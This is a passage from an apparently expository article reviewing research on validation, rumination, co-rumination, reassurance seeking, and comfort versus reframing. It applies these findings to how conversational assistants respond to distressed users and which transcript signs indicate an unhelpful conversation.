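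Evidence on plainer listening comes from trials of non-directive supportive therapy, in which the therapist listens, reflects and encourages but doesn't teach a method. Researchers often use it as a comparison when testing a treatment they hope will do better. Pim Cuijpers and colleagues (2012), in *The Efficacy of Non-directive Supportive Therapy for Adult Depression*, combined 31 trials. Supportive therapy outperformed waiting lists and usual care by 0.58 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but did worse than other psychotherapies by 0.20.

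The smaller gap disappeared once Cuijpers and colleagues accounted for which therapy the researchers favoured. A team that expects supportive therapy to do worse may train its therapists less thoroughly, or forbid them to discuss the client's problems in any useful way. But in their larger 2021 analysis of 331 trials of therapies for depression, supportive counselling was the only type of therapy that did significantly worse than the others, though it still outperformed usual care, with an effect size of 0.32.

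A broader review, *Research on humanistic-experiential psychotherapies* (2021), covers 91 studies of therapies in or near Rogers's tradition, including supportive ones. Clients improved by 0.86 standard deviations between the start and end of treatment. That figure is larger partly because it includes people who would have recovered anyway, so it is a poor measure of the effect of listening itself.

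Being listened to by a trained person seems to help many people with depression, even without a method for change, though probably somewhat less than a therapy that has one. These therapists met their clients for scheduled sessions and could notice when someone was getting worse, which is quite different from spending three hours a night going over the same quarrel with an assistant.

### Linehan's six levels of validation

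The American psychologist Marsha Linehan combined acceptance with change while treating suicidal patients. Many of them felt blamed for their suffering when therapy aimed only at change. Acceptance alone left their lives as painful as before. Linehan's dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), now a leading treatment for borderline personality disorder, therefore uses both. A course overview from UNC (2020) lists validation and problem solving as its core strategies.

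Linehan described six levels of validation. The right-hand column applies them to the missed birthday call.

| Level | What the therapist does | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Being present** | Pays close attention | "I'd like to hear what the day was like for you." |
| **2. Accurate reflection** | Says back what the person has expressed | "She didn't call, and you took it to mean that she doesn't care." |
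| **3. Reading cues** | Guesses at something unsaid, and is willing to be wrong | "Were you hoping all day that she would ring?" |
| **4. History** | Relates the reaction to the person's past or biology | "She left your graduation early, so I can see why this hurt so much." |
| **5. Normalising** | Points out that most people would react this way | "Most people would be hurt if their sister missed their birthday." |
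| **6. Radical genuineness** | Speaks honestly, as to an equal | "I can see how much this hurt. I don't think one missed call can tell us that she never cared." |

Linehan uses "validation" more broadly than most people do. Her "accurate reflection" is a simple reflection, and her "reading cues" is close to a complex one, except that Palo Alto University's *Validation in DBT* recommends phrasing the guess as a question. Only the replies that refer to the person's history or to what most people would feel say directly that the reaction is understandable.

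Explaining a feeling by someone's past can make a sensible reaction sound like a symptom. Anyone would be afraid if their partner had just threatened them, so a therapist shouldn't trace a woman's fear in that situation to a difficult childhood. Normalising a feeling carries the opposite risk, because it can also endorse what the person did. "Anyone would have cut her off" sounds like reassurance about a feeling but approves of an action.

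Linehan's method deals with this by separating what is understandable from what is wise. According to Palo Alto University's guidance, behaviour can make sense given someone's past without being acceptable or effective. The therapist looks for what *Six Levels of Validation*, a handout for practitioners, calls the "grain of truth" in the person's response. If the person has blocked their sister's number, for example, the therapist can validate the wish to avoid being hurt again, then ask whether blocking her will lead to the relationship they want.

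Radical genuineness is the level most at odds with mirroring. The handout warns therapists against treating people as too fragile to handle reality. An assistant that withholds every doubt because the user is upset is doing this, however gentle it sounds. A therapist working at this level would also be open about their own reaction to the person, which an assistant can't straightforwardly copy.

A small 2002 trial by Linehan and colleagues suggests what happens without DBT's push for change. They randomly assigned 23 women with borderline personality disorder and heroin dependence to a year of either full DBT or its validation alongside a 12-step programme. Everyone in the validation group stayed for the whole year, compared with 64% of the DBT group, but they maintained their progress less well. Opiate use fell in both groups, but during the last four months it rose again only in the validation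 group. The finding is tentative because the trial included so few women.

Hadjiosif, writing for counselling psychologists, finds DBT's focus on validation illuminating but worries that calling it a strategy could distance therapists from genuine validation. Rogers had much the same complaint about treating reflection as a technique.

### Experiments on validating replies

In the experiment on validation that researchers cite most often, Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti (2011) gave students stressful arithmetic and either validating or invalidating feedback. *The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) reports that invalidated students felt worse as the session went on, and that their heart rate and skin conductance (a measure of arousal based on sweating) rose. Validated students' heart rate fell, their skin conductance rose less steeply, and their negative mood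 did not change significantly.

The experiment showed that validation is better than being told your feelings are wrong. But the same difference would appear if validation did nothing and invalidation did harm. *The Power of Invalidating Communication* (Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues, 2016) repeated the design with a third group to separate the effects of validation and invalidation.

Ninety healthy volunteers attempted three arithmetic tasks that were impossible to finish in time. After each task, volunteers in two groups told the experimenter how they felt. The experimenter replied for about two minutes, with remarks such as "I felt exactly the same way when I did the task" or "you shouldn't be as stressed/frustrated as this". The control group wrote about their feelings in an online form and received no reply.

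Validated volunteers did not differ significantly from the control group, who filled in a form, in negative mood, heart rate or how safe they felt. The control group had lower skin conductance, perhaps because they had not talked to a stranger. Invalidated volunteers felt less safe than both other groups, and their heart rate rose over the tasks. Eight of the ten people who refused to take part again were from the invalidated group.

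Greville-Harris and colleagues concluded that avoiding invalidation may matter more than adding validation. That is reasonable for healthy young adults frustrated by an arithmetic task, but it may not hold for someone who is grieving or ashamed. The control group also received silence, so the experiment did not compare validation with a neutral reply such as "Thanks, I've got that".

Later researchers used more personal material. In a study described in Ohio State University's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive*, students recalled a time when they were intensely angry, and an experimenter either validated or invalidated the anger. Guideposts' *I understand why you feel that way* reports that, of the 307 students, those who were validated soon returned to their earlier mood while the others kept feeling bad. The article describes the others as "not validated", which makes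 the result sound stronger than it is, because the experimenter had told some of them that what they described didn't sound like anger.

Kuo and colleagues' own experiment tested the closest equivalent to a short message from an assistant. They had 126 students imagine being rejected by their mother or making serious mistakes in a job interview, then choose their strongest emotion. A computer then displayed a message for ten seconds, stating that either 90% or 10% of other people had felt the same way.

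Unexpectedly, students' mood improved more after the invalidating message (from 4.3 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 9) than after the validating one (from 4.1 to 4.2). The researchers suggest that the invalidating message relieved students after the upsetting story, or surprised them. Being told that few others felt the same way is also much milder than being told that a feeling is wrong.

Students who generally had more trouble managing their emotions gained more from the validating message when they felt ashamed or sad, but less when they felt afraid. Kuo and colleagues plausibly suggest that shame may ease when people learn that others share it, whereas agreement that a fear is normal can sound like confirmation of the danger. Someone terrified that a headache means a brain tumour may not be calmed by "Anyone would be frightened" unless the reply also addresses how likely a tumour is. The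 finding needs to be replicated because the researchers tested many combinations without adjusting for the number of tests.

A newer study compared being validated with being challenged rather than insulted. In Besser and Zeigler-Hill's *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters* (2026), 972 adults in Israel read about a therapy session in which the therapist either validated the client and respected their choices or was more directive and challenging. Readers of the validating version felt more recognised and less pressured, and were more willing to continue. But they were imagining themselves as the client, and the researchers did not measure whether either response reduced distress.

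Experiments that compared validation, a neutral acknowledgement and a reply offering another view, all equally courteous, would help in choosing what an assistant should say next. None of these experiments made this comparison, although others have compared comfort with reframing. Studies also need to measure how the person feels the following week, because agreeing with someone can just as easily make them willing to continue the conversation.

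## When repeated talk about a problem prolongs distress

Lyubomirsky and Tkach (2003) point out in *The Consequences of Dysphoric Rumination* that two decades of research had challenged a common belief among people who feel low, that they should examine their feelings and work out what is wrong. The belief is still reasonable, and it probably explains why many people open a chat with an assistant late at night. Whether examining their feelings helps depends on how they think about the problem, and a listener can influence that.

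### How rumination keeps a low mood going

In 1991, the psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema proposed response styles theory, which mainly claims that what people do about a low mood affects how bad it gets. Some people do something absorbing or tackle whatever upset them, while others ruminate.

*Rethinking Rumination* (2008), a review of the theory, lists several harms of rumination, which can reinforce one another. The person whose sister didn't call lies awake and remembers the graduation and the bad Christmas, but not the week when the sister brought soup every evening. These memories seem to prove that she never cared, which lowers the person's mood further. Rumination also makes people worse at solving problems and less likely to act, so the person doesn't make the phone call that might settle the matter. Eventually friends tire of the subject and offer less support. An assistant never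 tires of it, so the user doesn't lose its support, but this also removes a natural limit on how long the talk goes on.

Experiments support parts of this account. In four studies of memory, Lyubomirsky, Caldwell and Nolen-Hoeksema (1998) found that people in a low mood who ruminated recalled more negative events from their own lives than those who had turned their attention elsewhere. Nolen-Hoeksema and Morrow (1993) tested the effect on mood. They randomly assigned 24 mildly to moderately depressed people and 24 nondepressed people to spend eight minutes thinking either about their feelings and what kind of person they were, or about neutral things such as places and objects.

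The depressed people who thought about themselves became more depressed, while those who thought about neutral things became less depressed. Neither task changed the mood of the people who weren't depressed. *Indecisiveness moderates the relationship between rumination modes and depressive symptoms* cites later experiments that found the same effect in patients and in healthy people first put in a bad mood. Inviting a user to "explore how you're feeling" may therefore be harmless or harmful, depending on the user's mood at the start of the conversation.

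The best-known long-term study happened to begin two weeks before the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, when 137 students answered questions about their mood and how they usually responded to feeling low. Nolen-Hoeksema and Morrow questioned them again ten days and seven weeks after the earthquake. Students who habitually ruminated had more symptoms of depression both times, even after allowing for how depressed they had been beforehand. According to *Rethinking Rumination*, later research found that the habit predicts who will become depressed more consistently than it predicts how long the depression will last.

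EMJ's *Rumination Linked to Depression in Adolescents* (2026) reports a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.61 between rumination and depression. This figure probably overstates how much harm rumination does, because depression also makes people ruminate, and some rumination questionnaires include items that resemble symptoms of depression.

### Brooding, pondering and the question "why"

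Psychologists divide rumination into brooding and reflective pondering. They often shorten the latter to "reflection", meaning a private habit of thought rather than a listener's statement. *Mechanics of Mindfulness* describes brooding as people passively comparing their situation with a better one they haven't reached, and pondering as trying to solve the problem in their heads. *Perseverative Thinking Questionnaire (PTQ)* quotes a typical item for each: often thinking "What am I doing to deserve this?" for brooding, and going somewhere alone to think about one's feelings for pondering.

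Brooding is more harmful than pondering. *Brooding and neuroticism are strongly interrelated manifestations of the phenome of depression* notes that brooding predicts later depression, and that there is less evidence that pondering does. But the depressed patients in that study scored higher than healthy people on both, so a thoughtful tone doesn't show that someone is coping. Someone who says "I've been trying to understand why I react like this" could be brooding or pondering.

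The British psychologist Edward Watkins argues that the harm depends less on the subject than on whether the person thinks about it abstractly or concretely, a distinction that is easier to hear in what people say. Someone thinking abstractly asks why something happened and what it means, while someone thinking concretely asks how it happened, moment by moment, and what could come next. *Development and validation of a measure of concrete and abstract thinking* gives "what if I never get over this?" as an example of abstract thinking and "what can I do next?" as an example of concrete thinking.

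A person can go on asking "Why has she never cared about me?" indefinitely because it has no obvious answer. Any answer they find is likely to be sweeping, such as "because there's something wrong with me", which makes the next disappointment seem certain. *Adaptive Reflection on Negative Emotional Experiences* describes this drift towards global, negative explanations as the main danger of abstract thinking. A concrete question such as "What happened when we last spoke?" can be just as painful to think about, but it has an answer that may suggest something to do.

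In *Concrete vs. Abstract Processing in Repetitive Negative Thinking*, researchers had volunteers dwell on the gap between who they were and who they wanted to be. Those who thought about it concretely had a smaller emotional reaction than those who thought about it abstractly. The results only partly supported a second prediction, about how easily people could then pull their attention away from negative material.

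Reflections can be abstract or concrete too. If the person has mentioned keeping the phone beside them all evening, an assistant might accurately say, "You keep coming back to why she has never cared" or "You had the phone next to you until midnight." If Watkins is right, the concrete version is less likely to start the person brooding. Judging by the pattern in the Dutch medication sessions, the person would probably carry on from whichever one they heard.

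### When two people go over it together

Confiding in friends brings people closer, yet dwelling on bad feelings makes people feel worse. Rose (2002) tried to reconcile these seemingly conflicting findings in *Co-Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys*. Rose asked 608 American pupils, aged roughly 8 to 15, how much they and their friends discussed and revisited problems, speculated about them and concentrated on negative feelings. Pupils who did this more had closer friendships but also more signs of depression and anxiety. Girls did it more than boys, which helped explain why they had better friendships and more symptoms.

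In 2007 Rose and two colleagues published a study that followed 813 pupils from autumn to spring. Co-rumination predicted closer friendships among both girls and boys, but among girls it also predicted an increase in symptoms. The girls' result is worrying because the closeness rewards a habit that may be making their symptoms worse.

The link between co-rumination and depression is small. *The Relationship Between Co-rumination and Depressive Symptoms* (Dong, Qi and Zhao, 2025) combined 66 studies of 27,794 children, adolescents and young adults and found a correlation of 0.128 (95% confidence interval 0.106 to 0.150), which means co-rumination accounts for less than 2% of the variation in symptoms. The link was no stronger for girls than for boys, and it was weaker in adolescents than in undergraduates and adults, so there is little reason to treat it as a problem only of teenage girls.

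A correlation this small may partly reflect how researchers measure co-rumination. Rose's definition covers any extensive talk about problems, whether or not it leads to progress. Someone who spends two hours talking to a friend about their sister and then rings the sister would score about as high as someone who has the same conversation every night and never rings. Talk that leads to no progress might have a stronger link with depression, but researchers can't identify it with a questionnaire about the amount of talk.

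Co-rumination is also different from support. *Co‐Rumination as a Moderator Between Best‐Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress* measured both in the same teenagers. Those with more support from a best friend had less anxiety, depression and stress, while those who co-ruminated more had more of all three. The two associations were about equally strong. An assistant could provide either, and a user may not be able to tell which they are getting.

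### An experiment with 172 pairs of friends

Most research on co-rumination relies on questionnaires, which can't show whether it causes distress. Tudder, Wilkinson and colleagues therefore ran an experiment, reported in *The Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Consequences of a New Experimental Manipulation of Co-Rumination*, with 172 pairs of close friends, mostly women of about 19. They chose one friend in each pair at random to talk for eight minutes about their most serious current problem. They told 82 pairs to talk as they normally would, and the other 90 to stay on the problem, go over it several times, speculate about its causes and consequences, and talk in depth about negative emotions.

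| Average rating by both friends, from 1 to 7 | Talked naturally | Told to co-ruminate |
|---|---|---|
| How stressful and upsetting the conversation was | 1.92 | 2.62 |
| How much they ruminated during it | 3.12 | 3.44 |
| How understood and cared for they felt | 6.24 | 6.44 |

The pairs who co-ruminated were more upset and felt slightly closer, as Rose also found. But the extra closeness was mainly among listeners. Friends who described a problem felt just as understood after an ordinary conversation as after co-rumination, though their ratings may already have been too near the top of the scale to rise. Still, they gained no measurable comfort from dwelling on the problem.

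The experiment has limits. People told to dig into negative emotions will naturally find the conversation more upsetting, and one item on the rumination scale measured whether they had kept going over the same thing, which the researchers had told them to do. The women who described problems showed a cardiovascular response typical of feeling threatened, but only briefly, at the start. Tudder and colleagues didn't follow the friends afterwards or compare co-rumination with solving the problem. The results show that this way of talking is less pleasant at the time, but they don't show that it causes depression.

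### The case that co-rumination does little harm

Other evidence is more favourable to ruminating with a friend. DiGiovanni, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two to Co-ruminate*, recorded 85 pairs of student friends discussing a problem for eight minutes, without telling them how to discuss it. Each friend then watched the recording and rated how much they had been ruminating aloud in each 30-second interval. The more time both friends spent stuck at a high level of rumination at the same time, the more responsive each found the other and the closer to solved the problem seemed. When only the friend with the problem was stuck, that friend still thought the problem was closer to solved, but most of the other benefits disappeared.

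Simply Psychology's *Why Venting Together Works* adds that the pairs who ruminated together were in no worse a mood straight afterwards. The article suggests that shared rumination may help solve the problem. That goes too far, because the students rated how solved the problem felt, and nobody checked a week later whether anything had changed. A conversation that completely convinces someone that their sister is heartless could also feel like a solution.

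If people feel most supported when a friend joins them in going over a problem repeatedly, users will probably give high ratings to an assistant that mirrors them, whether or not the mirroring helps.

Studies that follow the same people over time disagree. The most useful ones test whether a person has more symptoms at times when they co-ruminate more than usual, which separates the effect of co-rumination from differences between people. *Modeling Heterogeneity in the Simultaneous Emotional Costs and Social Benefits of Co-Rumination* (2021) did this with 1,504 adolescents, surveyed seven times over four years. When they co-ruminated more than usual, they were on average more anxious, more depressed and closer to their friends, but some had only the increase in symptoms and others only the increase in closeness. Those whose symptoms rose most gained less closeness than the rest.

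*More benefits than costs* (2026) questioned 510 Dutch adolescents four times. Those who generally co-ruminated more, repeatedly talking over problems with a friend, were more depressed. But when an adolescent co-ruminated more than usual, their friendship was better and they were not more depressed. Co-rumination also didn't predict later changes in friendship or depression. In *Clarifying co-rumination*, a study of 83 girls, co-rumination was associated with depressive symptoms but didn't predict whether those symptoms would get worse.

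Young people who are already depressed may have more to talk about. Depression could also change how talking affects them. *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence* found that in pairs of friends with relatively many depressive symptoms, more support was associated with rising symptoms. It suggests this is because such friends co-ruminate, but it didn't test that explanation. *The daily relations of co-rumination and perseverative cognition* notes that researchers don't yet know whether co-rumination makes people ruminate more alone, or the reverse.

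*Reconceptualizing co-rumination* (2026) argues that researchers should stop assuming a fixed trade-off between closeness and depression, and look at what people discuss, with whom, and what they want from the conversation. DiGiovanni's doctoral thesis, *Beyond the Trade-Off* (2025), gives an example. Around the 2024 US presidential election, people took more political action in the weeks and on the days when they went over social and political problems with others more than usual. Their talk could be repetitive and full of bad feeling without being passive.

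When people keep returning to a painful subject, the evidence gives an assistant more reason to watch what the repetition leads to, and doesn't justify cutting them off. *The double-edged sword of social sharing* (Sels, Erbaş and colleagues, 2024) provides a useful measure of this in how precisely people can name what they feel ("embarrassed, and a bit jealous" as opposed to "awful"). The paper combined four studies in which 659 people reported their emotions during daily life.

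Sels and colleagues expected that telling someone about an experience would generally help people distinguish their feelings. Sharing was associated with clearer feelings later, but only when people ruminated less than usual about the experience. When they ruminated more than usual, sharing was associated with vaguer feelings. Both results held after controlling for how bad people felt, although confusing events might still cause both rumination and vagueness. A reflection that offers someone a word for a feeling may therefore work best before they have gone over the story many times.

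### When each answer leads to another question

People can also go over a problem by asking for reassurance. They get an answer, feel better and soon need to ask again. Clinicians call this excessive reassurance seeking and see it in health anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and depression.

Suppose a man asks an assistant whether his headache could be a brain tumour. It tells him, correctly, that most headaches have harmless causes. He relaxes for an hour, then wonders whether that applies to a headache on only one side. He asks about that, then about his age, then about an uncle who had cancer. Each answer brings relief, so he learns to ask again when he is afraid. No answer can rule out a tumour completely, so he can always find another doubt. Because he asks so quickly, he never finds out that the fear would have faded without another answer.

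In 1986 the psychologist Paul Salkovskis and the psychiatrist Hilary Warwick argued that asking for reassurance about health works much like a compulsion in OCD. Someone with OCD who fears that they hit a cyclist without noticing may drive back to check the road, or may ask their partner, who says they would have felt the impact. Then they doubt whether they would have felt it. Asking serves the same purpose as driving back, and it also shifts some of the responsibility to the partner.

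In depression the doubt is more often about whether other people care. The psychologist James Coyne described the pattern in 1976. A depressed person asks a friend whether they are a burden, and the friend says no. The person suspects the friend is only being kind, so they ask again. Eventually the friend becomes irritated or keeps away, which gives the person real evidence of rejection. An assistant won't become irritated, but the user can dismiss its kindness just as easily because a company designed it to be kind. Its reassurance also doesn't tell the user what their friends think.

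Not everyone who repeats a question is seeking reassurance in this sense. A person who received a frightening diagnosis that morning may need to hear the same explanation three times because they can't take it in. Someone who asks about a new symptom needs a new answer. The pattern to look for is a person repeating a question that has already been answered, with no new facts.

An assistant may not notice that a user keeps returning to the same problem. A partner knows when the problem has come up fifteen times in a week, but if the user opens a new chat each time and the assistant can't access the earlier ones, every request looks like the first.

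There is still little direct evidence about this use of assistants. In *Is AI making your crisis worse?*, clinical psychologist Goichman-Magril (2026) discusses users who turn to a chatbot for comfort at their lowest moments and describes a *Nature Medicine* study of 810 simulated conversations with nine models. Some replies that seemed supportive, including reassurance, encouraged avoidance and dependence, and the problems could grow as a conversation continued. When the researchers replaced a single reply at the point of escalation with a more measured one, the rest of the conversation improved.

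The most concerning replies in that study came in conversations about psychosis and mania, so it provides weaker evidence about everyday worry. Its simulated users also couldn't feel the relief that keeps people seeking reassurance. The case against repeated reassurance from an assistant still rests mainly on clinicians' observations of reassurance between people.

### Signs that a conversation has turned

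A developer or an LLM judge could look for the signs below in a transcript. The evidence for them comes mostly from questionnaires and conversations between friends, so applying it to chats with an assistant involves some guesswork.

| Sign | Example | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| **"Why me" questions** | "Why does this always happen to me?" | Evidence: such questions are typical of brooding, which predicts later depression, and of abstract thinking |
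| **Repetition without new detail** | The third account of Christmas matches the first | Evidence for repetition, which is part of how Rose defined co-rumination; clinical judgement for the lack of new detail |
| **Widening generalisations** | "She didn't call" becomes "Nobody has ever cared" | Evidence that sweeping thoughts mark harmful rumination; clinical judgement that a shift during a conversation is a warning |
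| **No next step** | An hour passes without a decision, a plan or a change of subject | Some evidence, from research on friends |
| **Rising intensity** | "Hurt" becomes "destroyed" | Mostly clinical judgement |
| **A question that returns after a full answer** | "But are you completely sure?" | Clinical judgement, from work with health anxiety and OCD |

*Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination* cites research showing that co-rumination increases bad feeling, particularly when friends don't try to distract themselves or solve the problem. A step towards either can be small, such as deciding to leave the matter until the morning.

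Repetition is hard to detect. Tudder and colleagues asked trained observers to score each minute of their recordings. The observers' agreement on whether friends were staying on the topic was about 0.95, where 1 is complete agreement. Their agreement on whether friends were going over the problem again was lower, at 0.59 for how strongly they did so and 0.68 for how much of the time. Repetition will probably be hard for an LLM judge to detect too, so its developers should compare its scores with those of several people before relying on them.

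Any of these signs can appear in a conversation that is going well. People often become more upset when they first say something they have been avoiding. Someone who says that their partner always humiliates them may be describing abuse accurately. The person who still puts out a second cup for a father who died has no next step to take, and may just want to talk about him.

Several signs that continue together over many turns are a better reason for concern than a single sign. One practical check is to compare the latest message with one from ten turns earlier and look for a new fact, a more exact feeling, a different view or something the person intends to do. For example, a bereaved person might retell the story of the hospital but mention for the first time that they had gone to get coffee when their father died. Most of the story is repeated, but the new detail may be what matters most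 to them.

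## What to add after a reflection

When an assistant notices a conversation going in circles, it can offer more comfort or help the person see the problem differently. In experiments that compared the two, comfort tended to make people feel closer to the listener, while help seeing the problem differently usually reduced their distress more. Most of these experiments were small, and none followed people for more than a few days.

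### Comfort first, then rethinking

People tell others about at least 80% of the emotional events they experience. The Belgian psychologist Bernard Rimé, who studies this behavior, argues that talking about an event brings the feeling back more often than it relieves it, contrary to what many people believe, because people retelling an event usually interpret it just as they did at the time.

Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, list three kinds of thought that can keep an emotion going. Someone whose sister forgot their birthday may have wanted to hear from her (a blocked goal), expected families to remember birthdays (a contradicted expectation), and concluded that she has never cared (the original appraisal). In this theory, the hurt will keep returning until the person revises some of these thoughts.

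A listener can respond in a socio-affective mode, by comforting the person and validating the feeling, or in a cognitive mode, by helping the person rethink what happened. *As Strong as We Are United* (Moura, Camilo and Luís, 2021) gives an example of each for a woman with breast cancer. A friend could tell her that it is normal to be upset by the diagnosis, or help her see that she is coping as well as anyone could. Rimé expects comfort to ease distress for a few hours and rethinking to bring lasting recovery.

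Rimé also thinks comfort should come first, since people who have just been hurt are rarely ready to change their minds. He had in mind several conversations over time, so a developer who has an assistant put a sentence of sympathy and a sentence of reframing into every message is not following the theory.

### An experiment with four kinds of listener

Nils and Rimé tested the two modes with 89 psychology students, who each brought a friend, partner or sibling. The guest watched a distressing nine-and-a-half-minute film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. Meanwhile, the student read instructions for a five-to-ten-minute conversation about it.

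The researchers randomly assigned each pair to one of four conditions. Some students had to be warm and sympathetic, while others had to stay detached. Half of each group also had to offer a positive view of the film, and the rest had to keep their opinions to themselves. Two days later, 81 of the guests returned and watched the film again.

| How the listener responded | Upset after the conversation (1 to 10) | Upset after the second viewing (1 to 10) | Closeness after the conversation (1 to 7) |
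|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort and reframing | 6.50 | 6.09 | 6.43 |
| Comfort only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 6.50 |
| Reframing only | 5.82 | 5.30 | 6.05 |
| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 5.86 |

Guests who heard a reframing were about 0.9 points less upset straight after the conversation and 1.4 points less upset two days later. Guests who received comfort were about 0.8 points more upset at first, but this difference had gone by the second viewing. They felt closer to the listener and less lonely straight after talking. Two days later, they were somewhat more likely to say the conversation had made them feel better, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

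The benefits of reframing did not depend on whether the listener was warm or detached, so a listener can offer both warmth and reframing. Two days later, guests who had received only comfort were about as upset as those who had received neither comfort nor reframing (second row of the table).

Nils and Rimé told every student who offered a reframing, including the detached ones, to insist that the guest's feelings were normal and legitimate. Because they tested only validation followed by reframing, their results don't show what effect reframing has without validation.

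The reframing also included good news, because students could explain that footage like this had led to tougher laws against child abuse, the closure of the cattle markets and the trial of Nazis at Nuremberg. An assistant seldom has comparable facts about a user's sister. The film was upsetting, but it wasn't about the guests' own lives, and people may defend their first interpretation much harder when the subject is their own life.

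Nils and Rimé also describe a 2004 experiment by Stephen Lepore and colleagues that had a similar result. After an upsetting film, people who talked to someone who challenged their view recovered better than people who didn't talk, but people who talked alone or to a validating listener did not.

### Comfort and reframing in text

Of these experiments, the one in *When chatting about negative experiences helps-and when it hurts* (2020) is most like a conversation with an assistant, because people typed about something that had happened to them. The researchers cued some participants during an online chat to recount the upsetting details, and others to look at the experience from a broader perspective. The second group felt less bad and had a greater sense of closure. They also used "you" more often to mean people in general, as in "you cannot always get what you want". A developer could look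 for this use of "you" in transcripts as a sign that someone is stepping back from an event. But the experiment compared taking a broader perspective with recounting painful details, so it doesn't show that a broader perspective works better than a good reflection.

Batenburg and Das (2014) compared comfort, reframing and silence in *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*. They asked students to write for 15 minutes about the most stressful event currently affecting them. Half wrote about their deepest emotions, and the other half about the event's consequences, the opportunities it offered and how they were coping.

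Each student then received either no message or one of two short messages, supposedly from another participant. The comforting message included "I understand how it must have felt". The reframing message praised how the student had dealt with the situation and said that learning from such experiences was important. The wording of each message was the same whatever the student had written.

Batenburg and Das found that students who had expressed their emotions in writing felt less negative emotion after a reframing message than after a comforting one or no reply. Their negative emotion averaged 1.64 on a five-point scale after reframing, 2.35 after comfort and 2.19 after no reply, and the last two did not differ significantly. The reply made no significant difference for students who had already looked for another view in their writing. Batenburg and Das had expected people to benefit most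 from a reply that matched their writing, which for the emotional writers meant comfort.

The result is striking for such a generic message, but the study had only 115 people in six groups, or about 19 in each. The combined effect of writing style and reply was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but narrowly missed significance once the researchers adjusted for how serious the events were (p = 0.059). The reframing message also contained praise, which may have lifted people's mood by itself. Batenburg and Das measured emotions only once, straight after the message, so they couldn't tell whether the benefit lasted.

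Other evidence is more favorable to comfort. In Nozaki and Mikolajczak (2023), *Effectiveness of Extrinsic Emotion Regulation Strategies in Text-Based Online Communication*, 116 students in Japan posted about upsetting events on a forum for three weeks and replied to each other. The students rated how much each of 1,823 replies had eased their feelings. Coders counted the sentences in each reply that offered empathy, another view, advice and so on.

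Replies with more empathy or more reframing brought more relief. Reframing and advice helped when the writer's feelings were relatively mild but made no measurable difference when feelings were strong, perhaps because people find it hard to think through a new interpretation while very upset. Nobody assigned the replies at random, so students may have saved their reframing for problems that were easier to reframe.

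These results conflict less than they seem to. The forum users rated their relief just after reading a reply, which is when Rimé would expect comfort to help. Nils and Rimé also measured how people felt two days later.

Pan, Porteous and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-brain coupling tracks emotional co-regulation*, found little improvement in mood even when a listener was asked to both show understanding and offer a positive reframing. In each of 20 pairs of friends, one friend watched an upsetting film, then talked about it with the other for five minutes. Negative mood among those who had watched the film fell from 1.77 to 1.54 on a scale from 0 to 6, which was not a significant change.

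This is weak evidence against reframing. Every listener in the upsetting condition had the same instructions, so Pan and colleagues could not compare reframing with comfort alone. They also didn't check how well the listeners did the reframing. Still, five minutes of kind and sensible conversation may not noticeably change how someone feels.

### Why people prefer comfort

In *Sense or sensibility?* (2017), 276 people imagined telling a friend about an upsetting situation, then rated four possible responses. They preferred responses that included comfort. People who imagined being angry or sad strongly disliked a response that only offered another view, while those who imagined worry or regret minded it less. Another view may answer a question that worried or regretful people already have, since they are unsure what will happen or doubt themselves, while angry people are often certain who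 is to blame.

In *The Dynamics of Interpersonal Emotion Regulation*, Pauw et al. (2025) filmed 208 people in pairs while one person in each pair discussed an upsetting situation. Both then watched the recording in 20-second pieces. The more the speaker had wanted a kind of support at a given moment, the more the listener reported giving it. Strong emotion was associated with wanting more sympathy and more help with rethinking the situation, although the researchers had expected people to want less help with rethinking. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a very upset user only wants sympathy, even though the forum study suggests that a new perspective may not help much at that point.

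Closeness is also a benefit. Rauers and Riediger (2022), in *Ease of mind or ties that bind*, followed 100 couples through their daily hassles and found that telling a partner helped people emotionally in some ways and hurt them in others, but predicted how close the partners felt. Couples may reasonably accept a slightly worse mood in exchange for closeness. That exchange is less attractive with an assistant, because feeling closer to it doesn't give the user a partner who will remember the conversation the next morning.

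The relief of being comforted can also bring people back to the same subject. *Intrapersonal, interpersonal and social outcomes of the social sharing of emotion* (Rimé, Bouchat and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of women who had been through a distressing event. More than half were still talking about it three and six months later. How much they talked at one stage predicted how much they talked at the next, while how far they had recovered predicted almost nothing. Rimé and colleagues conclude that the way the women talked prolonged their distress. But some people may simply talk more than others, which would produce much the same pattern.

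The 2012 experiment's figures don't support the same review's claim that reframing made people lonelier, which would be a serious drawback for an assistant with isolated users. Reframing had no significant effect on loneliness or closeness; only the listener's warmth did.

Satisfaction with a reply is a poor guide to whether it helped. The students in Batenburg and Das's experiment rated the two messages as equally supportive, although one left the emotional writers feeling much better than the other. Their ratings of a message were almost unrelated to how they felt after reading it.

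### Interrupting rumination without dismissing the person

Someone who has ruminated for years is unlikely to stop because a friend suggests another view. Edward Watkins, whose work on abstract and concrete thinking was described in the previous section, developed rumination-focused cognitive behavioural therapy (RFCBT) to treat this. Therapists using standard CBT often ask whether a thought is true, whereas those using RFCBT treat rumination as a habit and ask what sets it off, what it does for the person and what they could do instead. They can therefore work on the habit without disputing, for example, a client's belief that their sister doesn't care about them.

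The therapist starts with a functional analysis, a close look at one recent bout of rumination. They ask where the client was, what happened just before, how the thoughts developed and what followed. The client may always start thinking about the sister in bed, after checking the phone. The thinking may feel like preparation for the next disappointment, while also putting off a call that could go badly. The therapist then looks for times when the client thought about the sister and stopped, or reached a decision, and asks what was different.

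The client and therapist use the answers to make a specific plan. For instance, the client might charge their phone in the kitchen, or switch to a "how" question whenever they notice a "why" question. "Why has she never cared about me?" might become "How did our last conversation go wrong?" or "How could I find out whether she's angry?" The therapist can truthfully say that it makes sense to want to understand a painful relationship, then help the client see whether this way of thinking is working.

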